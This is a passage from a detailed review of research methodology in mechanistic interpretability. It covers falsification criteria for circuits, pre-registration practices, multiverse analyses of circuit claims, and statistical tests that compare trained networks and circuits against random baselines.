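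### What would refute the indirect object circuit

Lin and Liu apply their protocol to the indirect object study and list three assumptions. They don't say what would refute each one, but it isn't hard to work out:

- **Circuit completeness** means that the circuit includes every pathway the model uses for the task. It would be false if restoring heads from outside the circuit made the circuit's answers match the model's more closely.
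- **Pathway exclusivity** means that intervening doesn't switch on pathways that are normally inactive. It would be false if a head that does little in an ordinary run carried much of the effect after the intervention.
- **Metric sufficiency** means that the gap between the two names' scores captures the behaviour. It would be false if an intervention widened the gap while making some third word the model's answer, or if a circuit matched the model's average gap but chose different names.

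Completeness is already false in this strict form. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, 2026) tested the published circuit separately on prompts that GPT-2 small answers correctly and prompts it gets wrong. With averages as the replacement activations, the circuit reproduced 99.5% of the correct choices but only 15.2% of the errors. They then searched for omitted heads to restore at particular positions in the sentence. On 26,000 new prompts, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, and its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random extensions of matched size did worse.

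How much this matters depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. The model made only 225 errors on those 26,000 prompts, so the original circuit remains a good account of how the model gets the answer right, but it is a poor account of how the model chooses between the names, since that includes choosing wrongly. Vilas and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a proposed mechanism should explain failures as well as successes.

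A criterion for completeness also needs to allow for some missing pathways. Barez and colleagues report that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, so nearly all of them would fail a criterion that required every pathway.

The backup heads in the 2022 study count against exclusivity, because they are the kind of dormant pathway that the assumption rules out. This is less of a problem where the team patched single name movers, since the change could travel only along the direct route to the output. Lin and Liu fault the team for never engaging with a concern about parallel pathways that Makelov and colleagues raised in 2024. This criticism is unfair, because the paper came out two years before the concern was raised and did report the backup heads.

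Metric sufficiency is also a weak criterion. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the circuit recovered 95.6% of the average gap between the names but failed to reproduce most of the model's errors. The average gap therefore doesn't determine which name a circuit will choose on a given prompt.

### Blaming another assumption

Every experiment relies on auxiliary assumptions about the prompts, the metric and the ablation method, as well as on the hypothesis itself. When a prediction fails, a researcher can always blame one of these and keep the hypothesis. (Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem.)

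The 95.6% figure for the indirect object circuit depends on using average activations as replacements, and it drops to 64.4% when the replacements come from other prompts. A critic could conclude that the circuit isn't sufficient for the task, and a defender could reply that the second ablation method is too disruptive.

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict* distinguishes between predictions that fail because the mechanism is wrong, because the earlier finding was an artefact of the method, and because the question was badly posed. It classifies the circuit's sufficiency as an artefact, citing similar 2024 results by Miller and colleagues, but keeps the claim that the circuit's components are necessary. A defender may therefore blame the ablation method, but must then narrow the claim from "the circuit is sufficient" to "the circuit is sufficient when averages replace everything else".

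No single experiment can refute a hypothesis in isolation, but researchers can limit the available excuses by listing their auxiliary assumptions beforehand, as Lin and Liu ask. They can then test the assumption they want to blame in a separate experiment. For example, if an ablation method is too disruptive, it should also damage circuits whose workings are already known. If it doesn't, researchers can't use that excuse. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* similarly instructs its agent to explain why a refuted hypothesis failed and to restrict the new one accordingly.

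A large effect in the wrong direction is harder to explain away than a missing effect, which a researcher can blame on too little data. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) grouped heads that tend to be active together and ablated each group to test whether it worked as a circuit. In the model OLMoE, ablating one group had a very different effect from ablating random heads, but in the wrong direction.

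### Matching the claim to the evidence

Researchers also need to choose a test of the right kind. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims using the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung cannot support a claim on a higher one. Their main example is refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request:

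| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports | Claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Association, such as a successful probe | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention, such as patching or steering | Changing these activations changes refusal on the tested prompts | This is the refusal mechanism |
| Counterfactual, about one particular run | On this prompt, the change would have caused a refusal | The same change would work on other prompts |

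The ladder helps researchers choose a falsification criterion, because a claim that a model uses some information must be tested with an intervention that could fail. If a probe for refusal succeeds but changing the direction it found has no effect on refusals, the researcher can still claim that refusal is decodable but should drop the claim that the model uses that direction.

The top rung, counterfactuals, is harder to apply to neural networks. Joshi and colleagues hold that ordinary patching doesn't reach it, because a counterfactual requires a model of what stays fixed when one thing changes. But a network without random sampling always gives the same output for the same prompt, so rerunning a prompt with one altered activation seems to show what would have happened for that prompt. The difficulty is clearer for claims about concepts, such as what the model would have done if it had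 judged the request harmless, because researchers first have to establish which activations represent that judgement. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide.

Joshi and colleagues had language models grade 186 claims from 50 papers. The wording was stronger than the evidence in 53.5% of them, or 47% after the team excused conventional phrases such as "the circuit". These figures are rough because seven models agreed only moderately about the strength of the wording, and the grading guide put "encodes" on the top rung, while the paper's checklist for authors puts it on the bottom one. The team treats the result as a measure of how readers could misunderstand papers, and says it doesn't show that the findings are unreliable.

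### Circuits that are too broad

An intervention can change the target behaviour simply because it damages the whole model. *When Circuits Are Too Broad* (2026) proposes "mechanistic unit tests" for this, named after the small automatic checks that programmers run on their code. The tests apply to a circuit or a feature:

- Does the effect survive rewordings that shouldn't matter?
- Does it disappear on matched negatives, which are inputs that look similar but lack the relevant property?
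- Does the intervention leave other behaviours intact?
- Does it do better than cheap alternatives with the same budget?

A feature that supposedly represents praise should respond to both "wonderful" and "superb", but not to "not wonderful". A feature that only detects the word "wonderful" would fail both tests, even if steering with it makes the output more flattering. The paper reports that, in a small pilot on the model distilgpt2, testing only the target behaviour can miss such failures with word choice and negation.

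Stronger interventions usually have larger effects on the target and do more damage elsewhere. The paper therefore plots the effect on the target against off-target damage at several strengths, and calls this plot a specificity frontier. A researcher then can't make a feature look good by reporting only the most favourable strength.

A larger study suggests that many circuits would fail the test for off-target damage. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) automatically extracted circuits made up of attention heads and whole MLP blocks from five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. The circuits covered six tasks, including addition, science questions and indirect object identification. For most tasks, ablating the circuit hurt accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size and composition, so on those tasks the circuits passed a common test of causal importance.

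But ablating a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one extraction method and 5.4 with the other. The circuits shared many MLP blocks. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons instead, the differences rose to 29.4 and 26.8 points, but few of those neurons recurred across examples of the same task.

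This result refutes the claim that the circuit explains addition in particular, but not the claim that it is necessary for addition. Li and Subramani point out that models may reuse general machinery for many tasks, which could even help them generalise. A circuit made of such machinery is necessary for addition in the way that electricity is necessary for a calculator. The test can also support a claim that components are specific to a task. Ablating the components that belonged only to the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

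### Grades for four families of methods

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* grades families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictiveness. A method is reproducible if it identifies the same mechanisms across runs and small changes. It is predictive if researchers can use its explanations to predict what the model will do in new conditions.

The paper illustrates the last standard with an imaginary translation model. One of its neurons makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish, and in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. The explanations "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" therefore fit the data equally well, however often researchers repeat the analysis. They differ only in what they predict for new cases, such as a male nurse.

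| Method family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models first predict expert-defined concepts, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, and then compute their answer from those concepts. An expert can easily test the explanation by correcting a concept and checking whether the answer improves. But experts have to define the concepts for each task, and the concepts don't transfer easily to other tasks. Sparse autoencoders get a "no" for reproducibility because their features depend on the data. In one case, a refusal feature found in chat data did not generalise to ordinary web text.

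The paper gives no scoring rules, so these grades are informed opinions. It also grades methods on falsifiability, which is mainly a property of claims. A probe can be used to support "tense is decodable from layer 6", which tests on new sentences could refute, or "the model understands tense", which is too vague for any result to refute. Even attention patterns, which fail all three standards, can lead to a good test, such as the copying check on the name mover heads.

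## Pre-registration

A falsification criterion constrains researchers only if they wrote it down before they knew the result, and readers usually have to take their word that they did. Pre-registration provides a dated record. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Researchers enter their hypotheses, design and analysis plan on a site such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which records the date. They then follow the plan as closely as they can, and report and explain any departures in the final paper.

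The plan has to cover more than the threshold. The earlier criterion for the indirect object task, an error rate of at least 5% when "Mary" appears twice, doesn't specify which templates to use, whether to exclude sentences the model already got wrong, or how to count a sentence where the model prefers some third word. Researchers who decide these things after seeing the results could get an error rate above or below 5% without changing the threshold. The AsPredicted form therefore includes a question about exclusions. It also includes one about sample size, because researchers who haven't fixed the sample size can keep adding sentences until the result looks right.

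### Registered reports, test sets and hashes

In a registered report, reviewers judge the plan before any results exist, and the journal promises to publish the paper if the researchers carry out the plan. Ordinary pre-registration involves no review, so researchers can register a bad plan. Registered reports also reduce publication bias, because a journal that has already accepted a study cannot reject it for null results.

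Machine learning researchers have tried the format on a small scale. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* collects the papers from one pilot. The organisers of a later NeurIPS workshop asked reviewers to assess the arguments and the experimental design instead of comparing numerical results. Van Miltenburg (2023) proposed registered reports for papers that introduce new language datasets.

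A held-out test set is data that researchers set aside and use once, at the end, to check a finished model. It protects against a model that fits only the data used to build it. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, explain why this isn't enough. In one example, researchers predict how often other users will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares can be right almost 100% of the time, because few posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. Both figures can come from an untouched test set, and a researcher who tried both versions may publish only the more flattering result. Hofman and colleagues therefore ask researchers to register twice, once before training and again before they open the test set.

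The indirect object circuit has the same problem, because its faithfulness score depends on the ablation method. One method can give a high score and another a much lower one. Both scores would probably replicate on new sentences, so only a plan made in advance can show which one the researchers meant to report.

*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, uses "pre-registered" for predictions that the researchers wrote to a file, recording the file's timestamp and hash in their own project. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. A matching hash shows that nobody has edited the file since the hash was recorded, but it doesn't show when that was unless somebody outside the project holds a dated copy.

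### The debate in language research

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had argued about most of this before interpretability researchers did. In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned pre-registration, and only two of those shared a pre-registration of their own. They argued for pre-registration mainly because it separates exploratory from confirmatory work. They accepted that many good hypotheses come from looking at data, and recommended following up such findings with a pre-registered replication on new data. They also conceded that plans leave gaps, that a dishonest researcher can register a study already run, and that a field without much theory may have little to predict.

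Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) replied in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* with a dialogue between two invented philosophers: Zeny, who favours pre-registration, and Socart, who doubts it. Søgaard and colleagues assumed that reviewers would have to approve each plan, so their complaints about delay and paperwork apply more to registered reports than to a plan saved in a dated file.

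Socart's first worry is that researchers will explore the data and then register only what worked. Zeny answers that they should register before collecting data, and Socart replies that most NLP studies reuse existing datasets. That objection is weaker in interpretability, where researchers can easily generate thousands of new sentences or train new small networks.

Socart also defends a researcher called Ann, who expects one training technique to win, finds that another does better, and publishes this as though she had predicted it. Her colleague Bob expects and finds the same, but keeps switching datasets until his favourite wins. Ann has misdescribed her study, but her result is more useful than Bob's. Zeny proposes letting researchers relabel a study as exploratory, so that Ann has no reason to pretend she predicted the result.

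*Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how language models respond when a user argues for a wrong answer, is an example of relabelling. It predicted that the model's stated confidence would rise under such pressure, but confidence fell by 0.17. It also predicted that a probe would forecast correct answers better than stated confidence did, but the advantage was only 0.06, with a margin of error that included zero. The study's plan was to continue with no surviving hypothesis if this happened. The paper reports both failures and labels everything else exploratory, apart from two later pre-registered studies.

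Negative results are harder to establish than positive ones, because a single setting is enough to show that a technique can help, while showing that it doesn't help would require trying every reasonable version. Pre-registration doesn't remove this asymmetry. The asymmetry applies fully to circuits, since failing to find one with a single search method is weak evidence that none exists. Researchers can lessen the problem by registering the smallest effect they would care about, because a precise measurement can then rule out anything larger.

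Søgaard and colleagues also worry that researchers would register ideas to claim them and deter competitors, that going on record would make them defend their predictions, and that safe confirmatory studies would crowd out exploration. They conclude that NLP can tolerate false positives because other teams correct mistakes quickly. They would require pre-registration only for confirmatory work where errors could cause serious harm, such as medical or legal applications. That rule would exempt most circuit studies, but not a study offered as evidence that a model is safe.

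Evidence from other fields is encouraging but indirect. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites psychology studies that found smaller effects and more null results in pre-registered work than in other work. Less selective reporting would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency to pre-register riskier hypotheses.

### Predict, intervene, validate

*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, makes pre-registration the first stage of a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. Its example is a proposed mechanism in Elman networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. The mechanism involves dimensions of that memory that don't vary with the input.

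1. **Predict.** Researchers derive a prediction from the mechanism and register the test before they generate the test data. On 300 new networks, the prediction scored 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. At a cut-off fixed in advance, 97.8% of its positive calls were right, and it caught 92.0% of the true cases.
2. **Intervene.** They alter the network's weights or hold activations at a fixed value. They use controls and check whether stronger interventions have larger effects. Altering the weights behind the proposed mechanism caused the expected break in 393 of 393 cases.
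3. **Validate.** They test whether the claim itself holds in new conditions, without adjusting any settings. It held in 160 of 160 cases at 12.5 times the original scale.

The paper also reports that 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their pre-registered thresholds. This is at least as informative as the perfect scores, because it shows that a hypothesis could fail and how many the researcher tried. If all 15 had been false and each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, at least two would have passed about 17% of the time. A paper that mentioned only those two would have looked much stronger than it was.

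The procedure is meant for claims about a whole population of networks, so new networks can serve as test data. A claim about particular heads in GPT-2 small concerns one trained network. Researchers can test it on new sentences but not on a newly trained copy, because the copy wouldn't have the same heads in the same places.

### One behaviour and 15,840 analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity*, which revisits the indirect object task, is the most detailed pre-registered study of a circuit so far. EU law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the general logic of those systems, and a circuit might supply part of that documentation. The paper examines whether two competent analysts using the same model and software would produce the same documentation.

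It uses a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers run every defensible combination of choices and report the whole spread of results. Each combination is called a specification. The author took every option from a published implementation:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective that guides the search for the circuit | 7 |
| Ablation method | 7 |
| Source of the replacement activations | 4, for five of the ablation methods |
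| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold that decides the circuit's size | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

Two ablation methods need no replacement activations from other prompts, so there are 22 combinations of method and source, and 18,480 specifications in total. Every run using one search objective crashed because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840 specifications. No circuit met the size rule in 8,279 of these. The remaining 7,561 each produced a circuit and therefore a claim.

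Before the main run, the author committed the analysis plan to a public repository, with a threshold for each tested prediction and the code that turns a circuit into a statement such as "early layers, distributed". Because the code was fixed, nobody could reword a claim after seeing the circuit. The author also drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome, and kept a dated log of deviations showing whether each decision came before or after the affected result.

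The main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two different specifications chosen at random give different claims:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of specifications that produced a claim, and $n_c$ is the number that produced claim $c$. Suppose there are ten, of which six give "early layers" and four give "late layers":

$$F = 1 - \frac{6 \times 5 + 4 \times 3}{10 \times 9} = 1 - \frac{42}{90} \approx 0.53$$

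Counting pairs gives the same answer. Ten specifications form 45 pairs, and 24 of them disagree. So two analysts who chose their settings at random would disagree slightly more than half the time, even with a majority for "early layers".

In the study, the flip rate was 73.2%, far above the registered threshold of 20%. The most common claim, from 41.1% of specifications, placed the behaviour in a large circuit dominated by early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, placed it in a small circuit dominated by late layers. Agreeing on one evaluation metric lowered the flip rate more than standardising any other choice, but only to 59.4%.

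This prediction was not very risky, since earlier work had found that circuits vary with the method. The study also registered a riskier hypothesis, that the flip rate for these circuits would be indistinguishable from the rate for random circuits of the same sizes. It rejected that hypothesis because random circuits had a flip rate of 67.7% and the margins of error didn't overlap.

Taken literally, that would mean searching for a circuit gives less stable claims than picking connections at random. The author traced this result to circuit size. A random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every attention head and MLP block, so it always yields the same claim. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27.5% for the discovered circuits and 42.3% for the random ones. Searching therefore does give more stable claims than random selection, though two analysts would still disagree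 more than a quarter of the time.

Even the fixed-size figures average very different cases. Discovered circuits gave more stable claims than random ones at up to 200 connections, but less stable claims at 500 to 2,000. Above 2,000 connections, the claims never disagreed for either kind of circuit.

Circuit size also mattered for a prediction that passed. The author had predicted that the written claims would disagree more than the circuits' answers did, by at least 10 percentage points. The overall difference was 33 points, but it was under 10 at six of the ten circuit sizes. The paper reports the overall figure because that was the registered test, and includes the breakdown by size because the overall figure alone would mislead.

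All of this concerns one model, one task and the options in one software library. The author registered a replication on another model, Pythia-160m, with criteria for failure, but hadn't run it when the paper appeared.

### A prediction that came out backwards

Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, tested an idea about the geometry of activations in Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. Holonomy is the rotation an object picks up when it travels around a closed loop on a curved surface. If you carry an arrow from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator, and back to the pole, without ever turning the arrow, it ends up pointing in a new direction. Richards measured the equivalent rotation around tiny loops in the model's activations and divided it by the area of each loop.

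The prediction was that the rotation would be larger where the activations carry meaning. Richards compared loops in planes defined by two active sparse autoencoder features with loops in planes defined by one active and one inactive feature. The plan fixed 390 starting points, and counted only a difference of at least 25% as material. It also defined four verdicts:

| Verdict | Position of the 95% confidence interval |
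|---|---|
| Corroborated | Entirely above the threshold |
| Falsified | Entirely below the threshold |
| Inconclusive | On both sides of the threshold |
| Undefined | No fair comparison was possible |

The planes with two active features had 26% less holonomy (95% confidence interval, about 14% to 36% less). Without a registered plan, a researcher could easily have presented this as the expected result by arguing that the model's geometry should be smoother where it carries meaning.

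However, the verdict "falsified" does not distinguish a reversal from the absence of any effect. Richards also gave it to a secondary prediction whose interval included zero. Under an equivalent test, the opposite prediction, of materially less holonomy, would have been inconclusive. On the logarithmic scale that Richards used, the opposite of a 25% increase is a 20% decrease, and the interval includes both larger and smaller decreases than that.

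Registering the study also does not establish what caused the result. Richards notes that the control planes differ from the others both in meaning and in how strongly the model activates their features. In a later check that was not pre-registered, differences in how much the measurement distorted the loops accounted for about 40% of the variation in the gap. Richards therefore reports a difference between the two kinds of plane but makes no claim about its cause.

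### What a self-kept commit proves

Most of the 2026 studies that call themselves pre-registered rely on a commit, a dated, saved version of a project's files. The date comes from the researcher's own computer, where anyone can change the clock. *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* (2026) acknowledges that its dates have no independent confirmation. *Layered Mutability* (2026) calls its registration "self-asserted" and says that a hash will be sent to a public timestamp service before the next study.

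*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) argues that researchers cannot revise a committed prediction after the outcome without leaving evidence. That is true if other people already have copies of the project's history, but the owner of a private project can rewrite the history before publishing it. The team also designed a program to block publication of any result that lacked an earlier registration, but never connected it.

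A trustworthy date shows when the plan existed, but not whether the researcher had already run the experiment. Søgaard and colleagues point out that clinical trials have a clear deadline, because researchers must register before they assign the first patient to treatment. Experiments on language models have no such event. In the compression study, the team ran both pilot experiments and wrote both verdicts within about 15 minutes. Someone could run an experiment this short in private, register the result as a prediction, and run it again.

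Vaccaro makes the same point about experiments that treat language models as participants, where another run takes "seconds and pennies". She tested for anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate, to show how much a researcher could gain by searching. Across 2,430 specifications, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present them as a robustness check.

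A self-kept commit therefore proves little about a researcher willing to cheat. It is more useful to honest researchers, who might otherwise misremember what they expected, and to readers, who can compare the plan with the paper. In *Layered Mutability*, the code that produced the verdict didn't match the registered rule. The commit history shows the team corrected the code 42 seconds after recording the verdict and two days after registering the rule.

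Failed predictions are also evidence of good faith, because someone who had secretly run the holonomy experiment would probably not have registered a prediction in the wrong direction.

Researchers can also state precisely what they already knew when they committed to a design. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) used a public registry and disclosed that the team had already seen one model's accuracy on two benchmarks. *The Recall Trap* (2026), a study of how coding models retrieve context, reserves "pre-registered" for designs committed before any of the relevant data existed. It gives a weaker label to a design committed on the day the team first saw the main result. The team also withdrew an earlier reference to a pre-registration after finding that no such document existed.

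A stronger safeguard is to make the test depend on something the researchers don't yet have. They could register a prediction about an unreleased model, ask another team to write the prompts, or select the test sentences with a random seed taken from a public lottery drawn after registration. The seed protects only against tuning the analysis to particular sentences, because a team that has studied the same model on similar sentences will already have a good idea of what to expect.

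### When the plan is poor

Pre-registration prevents researchers from changing the analysis to suit the result, but it can also commit them to a bad analysis. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, the registered comparison with random circuits mixed circuits of different sizes and gave a result in the wrong direction. Reporting only that comparison would have misled readers, and quietly replacing it with the better one would have left them unable to tell whether other comparisons had failed first. Reporting both avoids these problems if the paper makes clear which one was planned.

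Richards found an error in his sample size estimate before collecting the main data. He had based the estimate on measurements from a different point in the network from the one where the feature directions applied. He re-estimated the figure on reserved pilot points and recorded the revision. The correction did little harm to the registration because nobody had seen a result that could have influenced it.

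Writing conclusions before seeing the results prevents exaggeration afterward, but the prewritten conclusions can themselves overstate the findings. Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, studied a small transformer that answers questions about cause and effect. The correct causal information is present in its activations, but on some problems its answers follow misleading correlations instead. Xun registered every threshold in advance, along with the sentence to publish for each outcome. Restoring activations at certain positions recovered 89% of the target behaviour on average, so Xun published the prepared sentence, which describes the suppression of the correct information as "localized" there. But the test used only 48 eligible problems out of 608, and recovering the behaviour from one place doesn't rule out recovering it from others.

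The same approach made a failure hard to hide. Xun built a detector to decide when the model needed an intervention, and the detector passed calibration. In the final test, it did not trigger on any of the 2,400 answers that needed intervention, so the full system behaved exactly like the unmodified model on those problems.

Registered reports are the most direct remedy for a poor plan, because reviewers can object while the plan can still be changed. A reviewer might have asked what a random circuit of 5,000 connections would look like. Review delays the main experiment, which matters more when the experiment takes 15 minutes than when it takes a year.

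### Reporting pilot work

Few researchers can write a good plan without running some trials first. They need to know that the model can do the task, that the code runs, and roughly how much the measurements vary. But the trials also show them which prompts and metrics give the answer they hope for, so a prediction they register afterwards may be partly based on results they have already seen.

In Vaccaro's template, researchers report how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. She notes that trying fifteen prompts before registering one is not necessarily wrong, but the researcher may have chosen that prompt because it produced the expected pattern. *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* lists the trial runs that preceded each registered test. *Explanation Multiplicity* discloses that, before the author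 locked the plan, a small trial had shown that some metrics would discard far more circuits than others. Xun's protocol requires researchers to report pilot results alongside the confirmatory ones.

Researchers should leave pilot sentences out of the confirmatory analysis even if they disclose the pilot, just as they shouldn't measure a circuit's faithfulness on the sentences they used to find it.

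*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows how exploration can lead to a proper test. Researchers often judge a description of a sparse autoencoder feature by showing a language model some text with certain words marked and asking whether the marked words fit the description. While exploring stored results for 500 features of GPT-2 small, Chen found a rule that ignores the description and only counts the marks. The rule scored 0.905 and the language models scored 0.838, where guessing would score 0.5.

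Chen had found the rule by looking at the data, and so labels that score post hoc. Chen then froze the rule, registered a test and applied the rule to 500 other features, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the language models. Chen also reports that results on a small sample from a different model, Gemma, were too uncertain to show whether the rule did better.

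## Statistical tests and measures of uncertainty

Pre-registration fixes an analysis in advance, but the analysis must still distinguish a real effect from one that would appear by chance or in any network of the same design. Researchers also need to know how much the result would change with other prompts or another method.

### Ranking a trained network among random ones

In *The Dead Salmons*, Méloux and colleagues set out a test that works with almost any interpretability method. Researchers choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and compute it on the trained network. They then build a number of computational nulls, for example copies of the network with random weights, and repeat the whole analysis on each one, including training a new probe. The p-value is

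$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of nulls that score at least as high as the trained network}}{B + 1}$$

where $B$ is the number of nulls. If there are 20 random networks and none of them matches the trained one, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The reasoning is about ranks. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be no more likely to come first than any of the other 20, so it would do so one time in 21. If a single random network matched it, the p-value would be 2/21, or 0.095, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold.

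The choice of null determines what a low p-value means. If the null is a network with entirely random weights, a low p-value means that training matters somewhere in the network. Researchers can also keep the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token before the first layer) and randomise only the layers after them, which tests whether those layers add anything. They can also shuffle the labels or use a copy of the model saved partway through training.

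Méloux and colleagues tried the second kind of null on Pythia-160m, with probes that predict the latitude and longitude of a place from its name. On the embeddings alone, the probes explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing the embeddings through randomised layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the randomised ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations. So the layers add geographical information, but a researcher who compared the probes only with guessing would have credited the layers with a lot of structure that was already in the embeddings.

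Probes for parts of speech in BERT gave a similar result. Only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it survives a pass through random layers.

### Testing 144 heads at once

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If none of them matters for some task and a researcher tests each one at the 5% level, the researcher should expect about seven false positives (144 × 0.05), enough to be mistaken for a small circuit. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is over 99.9%.

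The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 144 heads needs a p-value of at most 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. The smallest p-value that $B$ random networks can produce is $1/(B+1)$, so the researcher needs at least 2,879 of them. With 20, no head could pass, however large its effect. Even testing only BERT's twelve layers would require 239 random networks.

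Brain-imaging researchers often use a method that requires less computation. For each random network, the researcher records only the highest score among its 144 heads, then compares the trained network's heads with these maxima. A head that scores above all 20 maxima has a p-value of 1/21, which already accounts for the search across heads because each maximum was also taken over 144 heads. The drawback is that a few heads with erratic scores can set the threshold for all the others.

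Asiaee also suggests controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the heads that pass. This is sensible for a first scan, when a researcher can tolerate a few false positives and will retest the heads later, but it's too lenient if a paper's conclusion depends on one particular head.

### Testing whether a circuit is the right one

Comparisons with random networks can show that training matters, but not that a proposed circuit is the part of the network responsible for a behavior. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore compared circuits with the full trained model and with other circuits inside it.

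They tested six circuits. Two are synthetic, made with a compiler called Tracr that turns a short program into a transformer's weights, so researchers know the correct circuit. The other four come from trained models. The indirect object circuit and the greater-than circuit are in GPT-2 small. The greater-than circuit completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The induction and docstring circuits are in very small transformers. The induction circuit repeats a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

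**Preservation.** If a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, each should outperform the other about equally often. Let $\Delta$ be the circuit's score minus the model's score on a random prompt. The null hypothesis is

$$H_0: \left| P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right| < 0.1$$

so a circuit counts as equivalent if it wins on between 40% and 60% of prompts. The indirect object circuit won on 24%, the docstring circuit on 10%, the greater-than circuit on 7% and the induction circuit on 3%. To see why 24% fails, suppose there were 100 prompts. A circuit with a true rate of 40% would win on 24 or fewer less than one time in a thousand.

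This test is harsh on a circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt, which fails. But it is too easy to pass with few prompts, because a circuit passes whenever the data fail to reject the null hypothesis, and small samples rarely provide enough evidence to reject it. With ten prompts, a circuit that beat the model on only two would have a p-value of about 0.18 and would pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their tests miss a real difference. Circuit researchers could reverse the null hypothesis, as regulators of generic drugs do, and assume that a circuit differs from the model until the data show that any difference is small.

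The **localisation** test checks whether a circuit contains everything relevant to the task. If it does, the scores of the network without it should not be associated with the full model's scores. The researchers ablate the circuit, score what remains on each prompt, and measure how strongly these scores are associated with the full model's. They then shuffle the full model's scores many times and recompute the association each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a stronger association than the real data. It was 0.01 for the indirect object and docstring circuits, which failed, and 0.669 for the induction circuit, which passed.

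**Minimality.** A minimal circuit has no unnecessary connections. The importance of a connection $e$ in circuit $C$ is the average change in the score when researchers remove it:

$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big| s(C(x), y) - s(C_{-e}(x), y) \big|$$

Here $s$ is the score on prompt $x$ with correct answer $y$, and $C_{-e}$ is the circuit without connection $e$. To measure how much removing an irrelevant connection changes the score, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new connections, and repeated this at least 1,000 times. Removing a connection from the original circuit should change the score more than 90% of these random removals do. The circuit fails if any of its connections falls significantly short of that threshold after a Bonferroni correction.

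| Circuit | Preserved | Localised | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass (disputed) |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring result is disputed because the paper's appendix contradicts its main results. The appendix reports that fewer than half of that circuit's connections differ significantly from the random additions. The two GPT-2 circuits failed more clearly. The team could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect object circuit, and about half in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

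Few circuits in a real model could pass such strict tests, so the team also ran two easier ones. The first compares a circuit's faithfulness with that of 100 random circuits from the same model. The circuit has to beat at least 96 of them to show, at the 5% level, that it beats at least 90% of all random circuits. The indirect object and greater-than circuits passed when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections, and the other two passed when the random circuits contained 30%.

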